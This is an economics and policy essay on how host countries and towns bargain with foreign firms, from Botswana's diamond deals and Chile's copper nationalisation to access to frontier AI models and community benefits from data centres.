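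The government later brought into the country stages of the business that had always taken place abroad. Under a 2006 agreement, Debswana's diamonds are sorted and valued in Botswana, and in 2013 De Beers moved its main sales operation from London to Gaborone, the capital.

Botswana's government can ask for more each time its contracts with De Beers expire. In 2023 it threatened to leave Debswana, their joint venture, unless it got more diamonds to sell through its own trading company, according to African Arguments' *Why is Botswana rethinking its deal with De Beers?* The government and De Beers signed new agreements in February 2025.

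| Agreement | Share sold by the state's company | Share sold by De Beers |
|---|---|---|
| From 2011 | 10% | 90% |
| From 2020 | 25% | 75% |
| 2025 agreement, first five years | 30% | 70% |
| Next five years | 40% | 60% |
| Possible five-year extension | 50% | 50% |

These percentages are shares of the stones sold, not of the profits, part of which the state already receives by owning half of Debswana and taxing it. By selling more stones itself, the state earns a trader's margin and learns what buyers will pay. De Beers also promised about $75 million upfront for a development fund, further yearly contributions, a jewellery factory and a training institute, according to International Mining's *De Beers, Botswana agree on 25-year Debswana mining licence extension* (2025). In return, the government extended Debswana's mining licences to 2054, so for a generation it cannot threaten to let them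 lapse.

Botswana is now set to own more of De Beers. The mining group Anglo American is selling its 85% stake, and Botswana, which owns the other 15%, had a right of first refusal, according to Mining Weekly's *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer* (2026). In November 2026 President Duma Boko backed a consortium's offer that would double Botswana's stake to 30%. ABC News' *Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers to 30%* (2026) reports that the purchase was not yet final. Angola expects to pay about $180 million for 10%, which values De Beers at $1.8 billion, according to MiningMX's *Angola to pay $180m for 10% stake in De Beers* (2026). At that price, Botswana's extra 15% would cost about $270 million.

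The stake is cheap because the diamond business is in trouble. *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American* (Mckay, 2026) reports that rough diamond prices fell by 32% in the first half of 2026, to $105 a carat, and that De Beers made an operating loss. Laboratory-grown stones have taken many of its customers, and Botswana's economy shrank in 2025. Botswana bargained well for fifty years and won a larger share of the industry, but demand for its diamonds has now fallen. A country whose power over AI companies rests on one scarce input could also lose that power if the companies come to need less of it.

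### Copper in Chile

Chile went further than Botswana. In July 1971 Salvador Allende's government nationalised the copper mines of the American companies Kennecott and Anaconda. It offered to pay the mines' book value (their value in the companies' accounts) minus past "excessive profits". *Expropriation Without Compensation* explains that the government counted any yearly profit above 12% of book value as excessive. A mine with a book value of 100 that earned 20 a year would have had excessive profits of 8 a year. After 13 years these would total 104, so the owner would receive nothing.

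By this method, Chile owed Kennecott and Anaconda nothing. But Eden and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Theodore Moran that found Kennecott had recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, had received nothing by then. The policy was popular in Chile, but exports slowed and the country became more isolated, which added to the turmoil before Augusto Pinochet's 1973 coup, according to The Northern Miner's *Blast from the Past*.

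Chile got working mines when it nationalized its copper industry, and a state company still runs them. The copper was as valuable to the state as it had been to the previous owners, but some of an AI company's assets would lose value if a government took them over.

### When local-content rules backfire

Governments also use their bargaining power to make companies hire workers, buy supplies or process materials locally. Loubser quotes De Beers as saying in 2014 that pressure from Botswana, Namibia and South Africa had brought some cutting and polishing jobs to those countries, after years of the work moving to cheaper centres in Asia.

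Such local-content rules can cost a country more than they bring in. Suppose a foreign-owned mine imports pumps for 100, and the government makes it buy them from a domestic company for 130. If the state taxes the mine's profit at 50%, it loses 15 in tax on the extra 30. If the domestic company spends 60 on imported parts, 70 stays in the country, for a net gain of 55. The gain is smaller if the company's workers would otherwise have had other jobs. But a company that mostly resells foreign pumps might spend 120 on imports. Only 10 then stays in the country, which leaves the country 5 worse off after the lost tax.

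A company's local ties can also weaken the government's bargaining position. Eden and colleagues describe a study of foreign carmakers in Mexico, where the government had the most power when the companies wanted to enter the market. It lost some of that power once they had built close relationships with local suppliers and dealers, presumably because driving them out would have hurt Mexican businesses too. A government can more easily threaten a mine that has no local suppliers, but the people living nearby benefit less from it.

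### What AI companies need from other countries

AI companies depend on several things that are costly to move or replace.

| What a host may control | Why AI companies need it | What could weaken the host's position |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and electricity | New data centres need both, and suitable places are limited | Many other countries can offer them |
| Chipmaking | The most advanced machines come from the Dutch company ASML, and many key chips from Taiwan and South Korea | New designs or rival suppliers |
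| Minerals | Deposits cannot move | Substitutes, as with diamonds |
| Access to customers | Companies want the revenue | Customers who lose their incomes buy less |

Models are only files, so like profits they are easy to move, and a company can switch off its services from abroad.

A data centre is easier to move than a mine but harder to move than a file. If the 300 in the mine example had paid for a typical American data centre, about 73% of it, or 220, would have gone on equipment that the owner could later ship out. Assuming the equipment was worth as much elsewhere, the owner would leave unless it could keep at least 220 of the 800. The host could then take at most 580 after the opening, only 80 more than it could have asked for beforehand. The owner also has to replace the computers every few years, and each time it can put the new ones somewhere else.

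A government could seize a data center before the company removed the computers. But it would not get the company's best AI model unless it obtained a copy, and it might be unable to buy the next generation of chips. By contrast, the copper in the mines Chile took over from Anaconda did not need regular updates from the company to remain valuable.

Consistent with this, Eden and colleagues report that bargains with manufacturers, particularly in high-technology industries, rarely became obsolete, because a host that wanted the next product had to stay on good terms with its maker. A country's dependence on a foreign AI service may even grow after the first agreement, as businesses and government offices reorganise around it. A country that wants something in return for access to its customers should therefore ask early, as Mexico could with the carmakers.

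### Leicht's permanent periphery

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that countries without a developer of the most advanced AI could permanently lose most of their influence. His argument assumes that AI keeps improving quickly and that American companies collect most of the gains. American workers, he argues, would still have protections that foreigners lack. They could vote where the AI companies are based and would share in the tax revenue, and those who lost their jobs would have more places to go in a large, well-connected labour market.

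People can be harmed by AI that their own country never adopts. If a foreign competitor uses AI to make machine parts at half the price, a factory in Italy loses its customers whether or not it has its own AI.

Host countries may also be unable to buy the best models. Leicht lists three reasons American companies and officials might restrict access: rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, criminals can misuse it, and there may not be enough computing capacity for everybody. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model to a small group of organisations, none outside the United States. When it wanted to include more, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. OpenAI also limited the release of its Daybreak model for cybersecurity. A later executive order gave the government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days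 before their public release. Then, in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, the government used its export-control powers, which effectively cut off the world's access to Claude Fable 5.

Those events took place in the spring and summer, and Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2. The events are therefore better evidence of what the US government can do than of what foreign customers can buy at the end of 2026. But by late May, a few American firms had already had a two-month head start with the most capable model. Leicht worries that repeated head starts would add up as models became more useful in research and industry.

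Leicht thinks most "middle powers", his term for countries with advanced economies but no frontier developer, would fail if they tried to build their own AI. They have less money and fewer specialists than the leaders, whose advantage grows because good models help build better ones. To keep a domestic developer in business, a government would have to make its own offices and local companies buy from it. Those companies would be using worse AI than their foreign competitors, so they would need protection too, as would the companies that bought from them. The effect would be like that of a local-content rule for something nearly every business uses.

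South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and then competed abroad successfully. Leicht argues that opening up again became easier for them each year because they were growing faster than the rest of the world, whereas a middle power with an ageing population would fall further behind while it protected its industries.

He does not expect these countries to become poor by today's standards. If one grows by 2% a year while an AI power that started equally rich grows by 10%, after 20 years it is 49% richer but only 22% as rich as the AI power. This outcome is milder than full exclusion because its people could live well, but they could still be unable to outbid foreigners for scarce goods or defend themselves against a stronger army.

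### Trading sites for access, or building a fallback

Leicht wants middle powers to offer American companies land, electricity and political support for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the frontier models that run there. He thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing capacity it had already paid for. Countries that host American military bases or supply important goods could bargain with those instead. He also recommends generous unemployment insurance and retraining in place of strict job protection, and investment in things the AI economy will still need, such as chipmaking machines, precision manufacturing and medicines.

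The trade leaves the host in a weak position in a dispute, because the American company could block the host's residents from using a model while the data centre went on serving customers elsewhere. The host would have to threaten to cut the power, and might lose the data centre as a result. Not every country can make this trade. If dozens of governments offer sites, companies can choose the government that asks for the least, and Leicht accepts that poorer countries have fewer assets to bargain with.

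The restrictions of 2026 are also an argument for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country controls itself. A domestic model could be worth having even if it never matched the American ones, because it would give the country an alternative. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country with no other AI. A supplier without competitors could charge almost 100. If the country has its own model, worth 60 a year after running costs, it can refuse to pay more than 40. The domestic model could save the country up to 60 a year even if nobody used it, and it would keep hospitals and tax offices working if the foreign service stopped.

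A government can have a fallback like this without making companies use it, which avoids the spreading protection that Leicht fears. It could run a freely downloadable model instead of training one from scratch, although Leicht warns that Chinese companies, which have released many such models, seem to be moving away from the practice.

His best reply is that a slightly worse model is not good enough for some uses. In cyber defence or financial trading, a country's AI competes against somebody else's, and the better one may win nearly every time. An older model may be adequate for scheduling operations or marking homework, so a fallback would protect public services much better than it would protect banks or armies.

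### Bargaining over data centres

Towns bargain with the same companies, but their power is greatest before they approve a data centre, because they usually can't change the terms afterwards. A national government, by contrast, can rewrite its tax law after a mine opens.

American towns have used that power often in 2026. In *Should AI Data Center Neighbors Share in the Profits?*, Kern reports an estimate by the research service Heatmap Pro that at least $260 billion of planned data-centre investment was cancelled during the year, following sustained local opposition. Politicians have noticed the opposition. Texas governor Greg Abbott said in August that data-centre companies had "dug their own grave", nine months after appearing with Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment, as Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques (2026) recount in *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More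 Than Roads, Water, and Power*.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks rejecting data centers outright can be a mistake. In *Communities Should Capture the Benefits of AI Data Centers* (2026), she advises officials to negotiate better terms that protect residents and give them a share of the benefits. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, describes what developers have paid or offered, and an executive of the Indiana utility NIPSCO gives a much larger figure in Fortune (2026).

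| Place | What residents get | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Saline, Michigan | $10 million for a recreation centre | OpenAI, Oracle and others |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana | $50,000 bonuses for teachers | Meta |
| Ellis County, Texas | $15 million for an animal shelter | Compass Datacenters |
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 per household, if the project goes ahead | NorthPoint Development |
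| NIPSCO's area, Indiana | An expected $1.4 billion returned to existing electricity customers | Amazon and Alphabet |

Some of these sums are tiny compared with the projects. The recreation centre adds about 0.02% to the $43 billion cost of the data centre near Saline. The offer in Hazle Township, which some residents call a bribe, is more substantial. A household that invested the $10,000 at 4% would earn $400 a year. But the offer covers only the township, while data centres can raise electricity costs across a whole region. The Indiana agreements address that cost directly by having the data centres pay for their own electricity supply. Existing customers should also get money back, though that estimate comes from the company that signed the deals.

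Towns get less when they compete with one another. Suppose a developer would gain 100 by building in one town and 90 in another, and the second town would accept a payment of 5. The developer could keep 85 by building there, so the first town can't get more than 15. If the state required every developer to pay at least 40, the first town could get up to 50.

Secrecy makes this competition harder to manage, because towns don't know what others have been offered. Of 31 Virginia communities with data centres, 25 had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Tech Policy Press. It recommends banning such agreements and publishing full details 90 days before anyone discusses benefits. Brookings similarly finds that secretive site selection sets places against each other and rushes officials into deals, with community benefits added at the end.

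A community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises specific things to local people, is more dependable than a donation if residents can enforce it in court. But Texas stops local governments from requiring these agreements, and Tennessee stops them from making one a condition of state tax breaks, according to the World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress*. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, Governor Josh Shapiro now requires local approval and enforceable commitments on power, water and community benefits, and has barred state agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide a project's terms, according to Fortune (2026).

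*How Communities Are Bargaining With Big Tech Over Data Centers*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 38 states still offer special tax incentives to attract data centres, though lawmakers in at least 28 of them have introduced bills to change or tighten these. A state that gives up far more in tax than one of its towns receives in return has bargained badly, even if the town is pleased.

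When American towns refuse data centres, sites abroad become more valuable, so other countries can ask for more in the trade that Leicht recommends. They can ask for the most while companies are still short of places to build. But a government that accepts a data centre American voters have rejected may face the same objections from its own voters.
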